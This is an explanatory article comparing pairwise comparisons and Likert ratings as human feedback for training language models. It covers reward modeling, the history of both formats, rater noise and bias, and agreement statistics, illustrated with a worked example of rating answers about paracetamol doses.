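# Pairwise Comparisons and Likert Ratings as Human Feedback for Training Language Models

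## Two ways of asking people to judge a language model's responses

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Most of its training uses text from the internet, and a model with only that training continues a text in a likely way, which may or may not help the person who typed it. Developers therefore ask people to judge how good the model's responses are, then train it further to make well-judged text more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It can make up for a large difference in model size. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The people judging preferred the text of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to that of the original 175-billion-parameter model.

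Developers mainly use two formats to collect people's judgments of a language model's responses. In a comparison, a person sees two responses to the same input and picks the better one. In a rating, a person scores a single response on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. Many papers call this a Likert rating. The format limits what a model can learn from a judgment, because only what the person enters reaches the training data. Each format also leads people to make different kinds of mistakes.

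### A question about a medicine dose

Suppose a user asks a language model how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day. The user's input is the prompt, and the text that the model returns is the response. Developers often have a model generate several responses to one prompt, such as these three:

| Response | Content | Rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gives the usual limit of 4,000 milligrams in 24 hours, tells the user to leave at least four hours between doses, and warns that many cold remedies contain the same drug | 6 |
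| B | Gives the same limit in one bare sentence | 5 |
| C | Gives a limit of 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, in a warm and well-organized answer | 2 |

The person who judges the responses is called the rater, though some papers say annotator or labeler. A language model that does this job is called a model judge. A rater who compares responses sees two at a time, and might pick A over B, B over C, and A over C. A rater who uses ratings looks at one response at a time and gives it a number.

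The comparisons carry only ordinal information, meaning the order of the responses. The dataset records "A beats B" and "B beats C" in the same way, even though B merely lacks a useful warning and C could put somebody in hospital. The ratings seem to show preference strength as well, meaning how much better a person finds one response than another, because A leads B by one point and B leads C by three. Information about the size of differences is called cardinal. Ratings may not reliably provide it, since a rater's step from 5 to 6 need not be as large as the step from 2 to 3, and a stricter rater might enter 4, 3 and 1 for the same opinions. Researchers often adjust for strict and lenient raters by standardization, which rescales each rater's numbers by that rater's own mean and spread.

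Comparisons also don't show whether either response is acceptable. A careful rater would choose C over a fourth response that allows 10,000 milligrams, but the record would show only that C won, not that both answers are dangerous. When Meta's developers collected safety data for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of chat models, they added a safety label to each comparison. In 35% of the pairs, both responses were unsafe.

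Some forms combine features of both formats. In a graded comparison, the rater also indicates how much better the winner is, for example "slightly better" or "much better", which would distinguish A's narrow win over B from B's wide win over C. Other forms allow a tie, which is equivalent to giving both responses the same rating.

### How judgments become training

People cannot judge every response that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Most reward models learn from comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, and that the chance that a rater picks one response over another is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), the logistic function of the difference d between their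 scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences, so adding 100 to every score would not change any of these probabilities, and no particular score means "acceptable". With ratings, developers can instead train a regression reward model, which predicts the rating itself.

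In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model toward responses that score well. A developer can also sample several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Meta trained Llama 2 on the best of several samples and, in a later version, added reinforcement learning.

*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly, raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the other. The best-known example is direct preference optimization. It still needs human judgments, or a substitute for them, and any flaws in those judgments carry over to the trained model.

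### Origins of the two formats

Both formats are much older than language models. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment. He assumed that the impression an object makes on a person varies a little from one occasion to the next, so people often reverse themselves about two similar objects but rarely about two very different ones. The share of choices that go each way shows how far apart the objects lie on a psychological scale. Thurstone modeled this variation with a normal curve. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version in a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons.

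Rensis Likert, also a psychologist, published his scale in 1932 as a way to measure attitudes. Respondents marked how much they agreed with each of a series of statements, and the researcher added up the marks. Likert used "scale" to mean this total, in which the quirks of individual items tend to even out. In machine learning, a "Likert scale" is nearly any ordered set of answer options, and the answers are mostly not summed. A rater might fill in only one such scale per response.

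Some authors also use "Likert" for graded comparisons. Nathan Lambert's course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* does this, giving as an example the 8-point scale without a midpoint that Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models. Readers therefore have to check whether "Likert data" means numbers for single responses or for pairs.

### How comparisons became the usual choice

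RLHF in its modern form began with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a program's behaviour. A person could prefer one clip, mark the two as equally good, or mark them as impossible to compare, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers chose comparisons mainly because they had found in practice that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores, though they gave no figure for the difference.

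"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes an experiment in which a program that knew the true reward replaced the human. One system learned from the program's comparisons and another from its exact scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks. The paper suggests this is probably because the rewards varied so much in scale that exact values were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the rewards were clipped to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither format consistently did better. The experiment is evidence about how well an algorithm learns from each format, but not about how consistently people judge, since no human took part.

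*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, with mixed success. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) report that the raters in that project thought highly of the model's summaries, while the researchers found them fairly poor. For their own study, they kept in much closer touch with the raters and collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries. The raters expressed each choice on a 9-point scale of confidence that one summary was better than the other. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues discuss their decision to use comparisons rather than Likert scores in a footnote, which only cites recent work by others.

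Stiennon and colleagues did use ratings, though, to evaluate the finished models. Ratings can show how often people consider a summary perfect, which a win rate cannot. Raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The larger of the models trained on feedback received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the summaries that people had written.

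Ouyang and colleagues collected both ratings and rankings for the InstructGPT models. Raters saw four to nine responses to each prompt, scored each response from 1 to 7, and then ranked them all, with instructions that encouraged ties. A full ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so a rater can supply many comparisons after reading the prompt once. The researchers trained the reward model on the rankings.

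Meta went back to pairwise comparisons for Llama 2. Raters wrote a prompt, saw two responses from different variants of the model, and had to choose one. They then marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta said it chose the binary format mainly to collect the widest variety of prompts. It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

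NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets moved from ratings toward pairwise comparisons. HelpSteer2 (2024) offered ratings, and a follow-up, HelpSteer2-Preference, added preferences. By the time of *Users as Annotators* (2025), researchers were using the next release, HelpSteer3, as a set of pairs alongside other comparison datasets.

### What developers collect now

In a lecture covering events up to 2026, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on comparisons, reduced to a chosen and a rejected response, and keeps ratings as a supplement. Developers often turn ratings into pairs too. With UltraFeedback, a dataset of scores from a commercial language model, they match a high-rated response with a low-rated one and train on the pair. Lambert's account is a practitioner's judgment rather than a census. He calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of current training, and very few developers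 publish their human data together with the method behind it. He names the HelpSteer datasets as the best exceptions.

Users now judge responses too, alongside hired raters. ChatGPT has shown users two responses side by side, and *Users as Annotators* studies how to learn from the choices people make in such comparisons. Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, lets visitors compare the answers of two models and includes a button for ties. In 2026, about eight months after it began selling such tests to companies, its annualized revenue reached about $100 million.

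Other products let users give a response a thumbs up or a thumbs down. This is a rating with only two values, since the user judges a single response on its own. Most user prompts will have only one rated response, which rules out the usual training on comparisons. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns directly from such single labels, but Lambert's impression is that alternatives to pairs are rarely used extensively in practice.

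Responses can also be judged against written criteria. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model judges responses by principles of harmlessness that people have written. Jiang and colleagues describe a successor called SALMON, which extends the idea to qualities such as conciseness and honesty. If a criterion is precise enough, a few lines of code can check it without a rater. For example, when a prompt demands an answer in lowercase letters, the response that obeys becomes the preferred one. Written criteria don't determine whether the judgment is a comparison or a rating, but Constitutional AI and the lowercase check both produce comparisons.

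Comparisons have also spread in evaluation, where developers want to know which of two finished models is better. Before computing results, analysts sometimes merge raters' answers into fewer categories, which discards part of each judgment. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's raters compared responses on a 7-point scale, but Meta counted a win only when the verdict was "better" or "much better", so a model that was slightly better every time would have had no wins. An experiment on model comparisons in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) puts ties and losses for the first model in the same category.

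### Noise, information and validity

Arguments about the two formats often mix three questions that can have different answers. The first is how noisy each format is. Researchers measure noise by inter-rater agreement (how often or how closely different raters judge the same item alike) and intra-rater consistency (how closely one rater's repeated judgments match). A rater who gives response C a 2 today and a 4 next week is inconsistent, even if the average is about right. Christiano and colleagues were making a claim about noise when they preferred comparisons because people give them more consistently.

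A rating from 1 to 7 can carry more information than a comparison without ties, because it has seven possible outcomes instead of two. Jiang and colleagues similarly describe relations between responses as easy to collect but less informative, and scores as more informative but harder to collect. However, noise in the ratings can cancel out their advantage. The rater's time also matters, because ten quick comparisons may be more informative than three careful ratings.

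Raters can be consistent and agree with one another and still be wrong. If none of them knows the safe dose of paracetamol, they may all prefer C, which recommends an overdose, because it is the friendliest and most complete-looking answer. On a 7-point scale, they would all give it a 7. A reward model trained on either kind of judgment would learn to favour the overdose, and collecting more judgments from the same people would only reinforce the error.

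## How a rater arrives at a number, and where ratings go wrong

To give a response a 5 out of 7, a rater reads it, recalls some standard for a good response, compares the response with that standard, and picks the number that seems to fit. Raters can differ from one another at each step, and the same rater can differ from day to day. A single low rating could therefore come from a poor response or a strict rater.

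### From a response to a number

Raters don't always have a standard in mind, and may make one up on the spot from whatever stands out in the text. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a way to check for this. People rate how harmful prompts are on a 100-point scale, and some of the prompts say the same thing in different words. If a rater scores two such prompts more than 30 points apart, the researchers conclude that the rater was probably reacting to the wording rather than the meaning.

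Written guidelines help raters but leave gaps. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had raters score each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. During the project, they had to clarify whether coherence covers the earlier turns of a conversation and how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is unclear.

A rating also depends on what the rater has just seen. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, studied ratings of machine translations on a 100-point slider. After standardizing each rater's scores and allowing for the quality of the translation, they found that the previous score helped to predict the next one. Translations that came right after a high-scoring one got ratings 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that came right after a low-scoring one. Averaging 15 raters only reduced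 the gap to 0.12, because all of them had seen the translations in the same order. The effect shrank by about two thirds over a session of 100 items, perhaps because people were still getting used to the scale at the start. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each rater a separate random order, so that these errors tend to cancel out.

Earlier items can also push a rating in the opposite direction from their own. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that a text seemed less subjective when it followed several highly subjective ones.

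A rater's standards can also drift between sessions. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked the sentences they found annoying in research papers. One marked 5.6% of the sentences from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which came on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Because the sentences appeared in random order, the drift affected all groups of sentences about equally, so it distorted the absolute rate more than the comparisons between groups.

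Finally, the rater has to turn an impression into one of the available numbers. Some people use little of the scale. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), raters scored research questions from 1 to 5, and over 85% of their ratings were 1 or 5. When building *CompLex* (2020), a dataset of word difficulty, researchers found that some crowd workers gave every item the same answer, usually "Neutral", and discarded their work.

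When most responses are good, even a careful rater often has no higher score left to show that one is better than another. In HelpSteer2, for example, the average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4. Ties also happen in the middle of a coarse scale, where two responses of noticeably different quality can both get a 5.

A ceiling also makes agreement harder to measure. Researchers usually correct agreement statistics for chance, and the corrected figure can look poor simply because nearly all the ratings are alike. *Play Favorites* (2025) therefore also reports that all three of its raters gave the same answer 81% of the time.

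### Strict and lenient raters

Raters who see the same flaws may still disagree about how serious they are. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in machine translations as minor or major, and used a formula to convert the marks into scores. Two translators who judged the same items produced quite different distributions of scores. After looking through the data, the researchers suspected that both were doing the task correctly but one was harsher.

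The usual correction is standardization, which subtracts the rater's mean from each rating and divides the result by the rater's spread, here the standard deviation. Take two new responses, again called A and B, from two different raters:

| Response | Rating | Rater's mean | Rater's spread | Standardized rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6.0 | 0.5 | (6 − 6.0) / 0.5 = 0 |
| B | 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | (4 − 3.0) / 1.0 = +1 |

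A is ahead by two points in the raw ratings, but B is ahead in the standardized ratings, because A's score is typical for the first rater and B's is well above what the second rater usually gives.

This is the right answer if the first rater is lenient. But if the first rater happened to see a batch of excellent responses, A deserved its 6, and standardization wrongly lowers it. The two means alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is true. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, gives a small example with batches of four scores. In a batch of 25, 50, 50 and 75, a score of 50 standardizes to 0. If one of the 50s becomes a 0, the other standardizes to +0.39, and if it becomes a 100, the other standardizes to −0.39, even though that translation and its raw score haven't changed.

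Knowles also recalculated real rankings from WMT, an annual machine translation competition that standardizes its scores, after removing the human translations that raters had scored alongside the machine ones. Removing them should not affect the order of the machine systems. When raters scored isolated sentences, and nearly every batch included every system, the order changed in 4 of 21 rankings. When raters scored sentences within whole documents, and often saw only some of the systems, it changed in 18 of 25. Many of the changes were small, such as two close systems swapping places. Knowles suggests having all raters score one shared set of items and using those scores to calculate each rater's correction. This may still fail if people rate differently when the mix of items changes.

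It therefore helps to assign the work well from the start. Riley and colleagues simulated many evaluations by sampling from their data, and checked how often a repeated evaluation would give the same ranking of translation systems. Having one rater score every system's translation of a document roughly doubled this stability for English to German, compared with assigning translations without any grouping. Standardizing the scores as well usually improved stability only modestly, but it helped much more when translations were not grouped or when a few raters did most of the work. Riley and colleagues recommend standardization only weakly.

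Standardizing a person's ratings requires estimating their mean and spread, which takes a fair number of ratings. *QoNext* (2025) standardized 15,768 ratings of model answers, with each participant judging 54 answers per session. A conference reviewer may see only a handful of papers, and the program chair of a 2012 machine learning conference reported that normalizing reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful". A user who clicks thumbs up once has no measurable spread. Standardization also removes real differences in how strongly people feel, along with differences in how they use the scale.

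### Steps of unequal size

Standardization shifts and stretches a rater's whole scale, so it cannot correct for steps of unequal size. With the paracetamol answers, the step from 2 to 4 might separate a dangerous dose from a safe one, while the step from 4 to 6 might only add some useful detail. If one model gets two 4s and another gets a 2 and a 6, both average 4, but most people would rather have the first model answer medical questions.

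Averaging Likert ratings assumes that every step on the scale is worth the same amount, a strong assumption that researchers rarely defend. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) cites a survey of 38 papers that used Likert scales to evaluate generated text. In 31 of them, the researchers treated the steps as equal, and only one paper gave a justification.

### Whether average ratings reflect preferences

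Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's main argument concerns the usual way of evaluating models, which is to average each model's ratings across raters and declare the model with the highest average the best. They analyze this method with utility theory, the branch of economics that studies how people value uncertain outcomes. A person's utility from a text is how good that person finds it. A model is like a lottery because nobody knows in advance which text it will produce, and its average rating is an estimate of the lottery's expected utility.

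Expected utility matches a person's preferences only if those preferences obey rules called the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. For instance, the person must be able to compare any two lotteries, and must not prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Another rule is independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options should not change the preference. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think people often break this rule. A company might prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y, but if both also produced the same share of offensive text, it might find both unusable and stop caring which was better.

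They also point out that ratings can reverse a preference even if the rater is consistent and treats every step on the scale as equal. Suppose a rater always rounds up to the next whole number. Model X writes two stories that the rater values at 2.9 each, and model Y writes one worth 2.1 and one worth 3.1. The rater values X's stories more on average, at 2.9 against 2.6. But after rounding, X gets two 3s and Y gets a 3 and a 4, so Y has the higher average rating, at 3.5 against 3. This can only happen if the true averages are less than a point apart, but developers often compare a model with one that is only slightly better or worse.

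Averaging ratings from several people also requires them to agree on the best and worst possible outcomes and give those outcomes the same numbers. Translators might manage this if they have a correct and an incorrect translation as reference points. But there is no single best story, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that even an improved rating procedure won't work for open-ended writing.

Their alternative is system-level probabilistic assessment, or SPA. Each person reads several texts from two systems and then estimates, from 0 to 100%, the chance that one system writes better than the other. The researchers average these estimates and test whether the result differs from 50%. Each person decides how much an occasional terrible text should count.

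In a test of SPA, 90 crowd workers read stories by a human and by four sizes of GPT-3, for five prompts each, and judged the stories both with SPA and with ratings from 1 to 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected people to prefer each GPT-3 model to the next smaller one, to prefer the human to the smallest model, and to have no preference between the human and the largest. The SPA results matched all five expectations, but the ratings matched only two and were significantly higher for the largest model than for the human.

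The ratings did not do quite as badly as that count suggests. They ranked the four GPT-3 models in the expected order, though two of the three differences were not statistically significant. The surprising result for the human writer was only significant at the 10% level. The expectations are also educated guesses, based on model size and an earlier study. SPA is limited too, because it doesn't measure how much better one system is than another, and it doesn't produce judgments of individual responses that could be used to train a reward model.

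### Raters with unknown scales

Standardization assumes that raters' scales differ only by a shift and a stretch. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, ask what can be learned from scores without that assumption. In their model, each item has a true value, and each rater converts true values into scores by an unknown rule, which can be anything that gives better items higher scores. Many researchers believed that such scores are useful only for ranking the items that each rater scored.

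Wang and Shah start with two raters who each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither rater has compared the items, so someone who trusts only rankings would have to guess at random which is better. They prove that no deterministic rule for choosing between the items always does better than a random guess. For example, if one rater scores everything between 0 and 1 and the other scores everything between 1 and 2, picking the higher score means picking whichever item the second rater saw, which is right half the time. With more raters, comparing mean or median scores still doesn't guarantee doing better than guessing.

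A randomized rule, however, does beat a coin flip for every possible pair of scales. It picks the higher-scoring item more than half the time, and more often when the gap between the scores is larger. In one version, the probability of picking that item is (1 + g / (1 + g)) / 2, where g is the gap.

Suppose two items have true values of 0.8 and 0.2, the first rater reports true values, and the second adds 1 to everything. If the second rater gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.2, and the rule picks the better item about 81% of the time. If the second rater gets the worse item, the scores are 1.2 and 0.8, and the rule is right about 36% of the time. On average, it is right about 58% of the time. The rule beats chance because the gap between the scores is larger when the rater's bias adds to the true difference than when it works against it.

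This protection makes the randomized rule less accurate than picking the higher score when raters are perfectly calibrated. In a simulation with two such raters, the randomized rule made about 25% fewer errors than a coin toss, whereas picking the higher score would have made none. With one biased rater, the randomized rule made about 9% fewer errors than a coin toss, while picking the higher score did no better than chance.

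Developers are unlikely to train a reward model this way, but the proof shows that badly calibrated scores can contain more information than a ranking. It assumes that raters always give a better item a strictly higher score. On a 7-point scale, this assumption fails whenever two responses of unequal quality both get a 5, and Wang and Shah warn that people who rate quickly for small payments may not be so consistent.

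### Reducing the errors

Giving each point on the scale a clear meaning seems to help. In *Meta Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, the trade publication Slator describes XSTS, a five-point scale for translations where 1 means no equivalence in meaning and 5 means exact equivalence. Raters agreed more on this scale than on the continuous scale that is more common in the field. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales because they avoid rounding. Both may be right, since a fine scale loses less detail and defined points help people use a scale in the same way. Some of the higher agreement could also come from XSTS's focus on meaning over fluency, since fluency is more subjective.

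More points on a scale are useful only if people can tell them apart. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reduced its style scale from five levels to three after people in a pilot found five confusing. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) instead used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that recorded a score from 1 to 100. The slider hid the number so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores.

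Raters can also slow down and look harder. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) required raters to edit any summary they found fault with, which significantly reduced the variation between raters, even in their ratings.

Scoring attributes separately can show why a response did well, but the scores may overlap. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, so the second score added little to the first. Verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness. Collecting each attribute in a separate task reduces this overlap, according to the survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), but costs more. Scoring attributes first can also affect the overall score. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) suggests that filling in six specific scores first may have led raters to base their overall score mainly on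 those six.

Removing careless raters has a clearer effect. In the translation data that Mathur and colleagues studied, the previous score influenced rejected raters about six times as much as good ones. Developers often find careless raters with attention checks, such as deliberately damaged responses that should score low.

HelpSteer2 combined several of these measures. At least three raters scored each response, and they scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other so that a large difference in quality would show up in the scores. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first round to 0.706 after Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, added reviews and removed unreliable raters. It reached 0.791 after they dropped responses on which raters still differed by more than two points.

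Some of that increase in agreement came from how the project filtered its ratings. It collected up to five ratings per response, kept the three that agreed most, and left about half of all annotations out of the final dataset. This filtering raises agreement whether the discarded ratings were mistakes or sincere minority views.

### What ratings offer that comparisons don't

Despite these problems, ratings can show whether a response is acceptable on its own, and some qualities seem to call for this kind of judgment. In the study of realistic conversations, raters struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, because they saw a reply as either making sense or not. The researchers concluded that forcing a comparison would add noise, so they asked for a yes-or-no judgment.

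A rater can score a response without reading a second one, and researchers can reuse that score in many pairs. Ten ratings are enough to order all 45 possible pairs of ten responses to a prompt, apart from ties. Kirk and colleagues chose ratings partly because researchers can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse. They acknowledge that ratings take more mental effort and are harder to compare between raters.

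Ratings can also be used to compare responses to different prompts, provided raters hold, say, poems and tax advice to the same standard. A reward model trained on these ratings scores every response on the raters' scale. Wang and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry scores don't allow such comparisons, because training fixes only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. A poem and an answer to a tax question may both score 3 under a Bradley–Terry model without being equally good.

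## How a rater picks the better of two responses, and where comparisons go wrong

To compare two responses, a rater reads both, notices how they differ, decides which differences matter, and chooses the better one. Unlike someone rating a single response, the rater doesn't have to recall a standard for a good response, because the other response serves as one, or turn an impression into a number. Researchers often describe comparison as easier and more consistent than rating, as Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) do in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*.

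### From two responses to a choice

Suppose a rater sees answers A and B to the paracetamol question side by side. Both give the correct limit, so the rater focuses on the four-hour interval and the warning about cold remedies, which only A includes. A rater who is thinking about safety will pick A, and one who wanted a single number quickly may pick B.

People seem to judge similar responses by their few differences. If each model had one fixed level of quality, the Bradley–Terry model would predict how often any model beats any other. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests this prediction on 1.8 million votes from Arena. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as predicted, and votes between different models from one lab were 1.12 times as decisive. The reason may be that near-copies share most of their content, so the details that differ decide the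 vote. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

A rater's leniency doesn't affect the choice between two responses if it applies equally to both. If a lenient rater's impression of every response is L points too high, the difference between two responses is (a + L) − (b + L), which is just a − b. Unequal steps on a rater's personal scale don't matter either, since any scale that places better responses higher leads to the same choice. Comparisons therefore don't need standardization. However, a rater who forgives curt answers but not long ones will be biased toward the short answer whenever they compare the two.

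### How noise depends on the gap

In Thurstone's account of varying impressions, the chance of picking A over B is the area under a standard normal curve to the left of d/s, where d is the gap between the average impressions that the two responses make and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions. The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with the logistic one, which gives these probabilities:

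| Gap between scores | One rater picks the better response | Majority of three picks it | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 82% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| 4 | 98% | 99.9% | 96% |

The choice of curve makes little difference. A normal curve matched to the same 73% at a gap of 1 gives 62%, 89% and 99% at the other gaps. The two curves differ mainly in how often a much worse response wins.

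A majority vote helps least when the two responses are close, which is when raters make the most mistakes. At a gap of 0.5, all three raters pick the better response 24% of the time and exactly two of them do so 44% of the time, so the majority is right 68% of the time. Reaching 90% would take about 25 raters. These figures assume that raters err independently, but a misleading detail can fool many of them at once.

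The last column shows why low agreement doesn't prove that raters are careless. Two raters whose choices follow the formula perfectly will agree only 53% of the time on a pair with a gap of 0.5, barely more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Anthropic's researchers checked the logistic curve against real choices in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They measured how often crowd workers chose the response that a reward model scored higher, at different gaps between the two scores. The results lay close to the curve for a reward model trained and tested on helpfulness. When the data also included judgments of harmfulness, the reward model was slightly underconfident. Because training had fitted the scores to this same curve, the check is evidence about choices on average, and an individual rater could still behave quite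 differently.

### How often raters agree

The early projects reported agreement rates of roughly 60% to 80%, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose at random. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with researchers on 77% of summary pairs, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group who had not taken the screening test. Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed only about 63% of the time.

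If every pair had the same gap, agreement of 73% would mean that each rater picked the better response about 84% of the time. Real datasets mix easy and hard pairs, and the mix strongly affects agreement. In the summarization project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Anthropic's researchers suspected that their sample of about 320 pairs was unusually poor. They had also chosen their crowd workers for the quality of their conversations with the model and had not filtered them by agreement.

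In the summarization data, replacing one rater's judgment with a vote of three raters modestly raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected one judgment per pair so they could cover more pairs.

Newer figures vary even more, partly because researchers count agreement differently. In *TaP* (2025), people could choose either response or a tie, and agreement on 300 pairs approached 80%. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), Jha reanalyzed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. The experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. That is much more disagreement than in the older figures, partly because Jha counts a tie against a win as a disagreement, whereas Stiennon and colleagues left out every pair on which either person was indifferent.

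### Careless mistakes and differences in taste

Two raters may choose differently because one of them misread a response, or because they want different things. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement among raters, separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn.

One choice per person isn't enough to tell whether raters are unsure or disagree with each other. Suppose 62 out of 100 people pick response A over response B. All 100 might be unsure, each with a 62% chance of picking A, or 62 might firmly prefer A and 38 firmly prefer B. Asking everyone again would distinguish these cases, because unsure raters would repeat their choice only about 53% of the time, while those with firm preferences would nearly always repeat theirs.

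Few projects ask raters to repeat their comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of what people want from chatbots that remember things about them, had ten participants return after three days and repeat 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, which is the rate expected from a person who picks their favourite 80% of the time. They repeated 73.9% of choices where they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The group was small and the task was personal, but the result suggests that some disagreement between raters arises because individual raters are inconsistent.

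Inconsistent judgments can still be useful. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a person who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference, and training on it can be defensible. The same frequency could also come from the order of the responses or their surface wording, and a model should not learn those effects. Repeating a comparison also won't reveal whether raters interpret the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both can be perfectly consistent.

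Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied pairs on which raters disagreed about the winner. They set aside pairs where everyone gave a tie or only a slight preference, which left about 39% of MultiPref. In a sample of these pairs, they found the following causes, several of which could apply to one pair:

| Cause of disagreement | Share of sampled MultiPref disagreements |
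|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% |
| Formatting | 20% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% |

Across MultiPref and HelpSteer2, more than 75% of disagreements between raters involved factors such as detail, complexity or unclear prompts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste. The evidence is suggestive, but the researchers assigned the causes by reading the examples and agreed only moderately with one another. They could have mistaken a rater's careless choice of a shorter answer for a preference for brevity.

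Raters can disagree however careful they are. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives a MultiPref example in which the user asks whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One response says no, and the other calls it an open question. Two raters chose differently, on a question that philosophers might also disagree about.

Other disagreements disappear when people discuss them. When the researchers on the summarization project discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose from between 65% and 80% to about 95%. Perhaps colleagues pointed out things they had overlooked. But a persuasive colleague can also win others over without being right, so the increase can't all be counted as corrected mistakes.

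### Order, length, formatting and tone

Comparisons can have an order effect that single ratings can't, because one of the two responses has to come first. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in favour of the second response. Raters may have remembered the second response better, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. If order alone caused the difference, it was equivalent to a score gap of about 0.1, which would matter mainly when the responses are nearly equal. That is far smaller than the order effects in some model judges. Preferences in MultiPref favour the second response by 1.78 to 1, but Jha doesn't test whether order is the reason.

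Swapping the order of two responses helps show whether a rater prefers one response or just the position it appears in. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) tested people on 15 pairs of responses for each instruction, then on the same pairs with the order within each pair reversed. A person who picks the first response both times has reacted to position. Most projects can't afford to collect every comparison twice, but randomizing the order at least keeps the effect from consistently favouring one model.

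Length is probably harder to deal with, because raters can see it before reading, and a longer answer may be more useful. Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit its influence by using only posts with human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Their model still learned to write longer summaries. After they controlled for length, people preferred its summaries to human ones around 65% of the time, down about five percentage points. Length also explained about a third of the model's advantage over one of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries. That third is bias only to the extent that the extra words didn't help the reader.

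Headings and lists are just as easy to spot, and raters disagree about when they are appropriate. Correcting for an average preference for length or lists would therefore make the description of some raters' choices less accurate.

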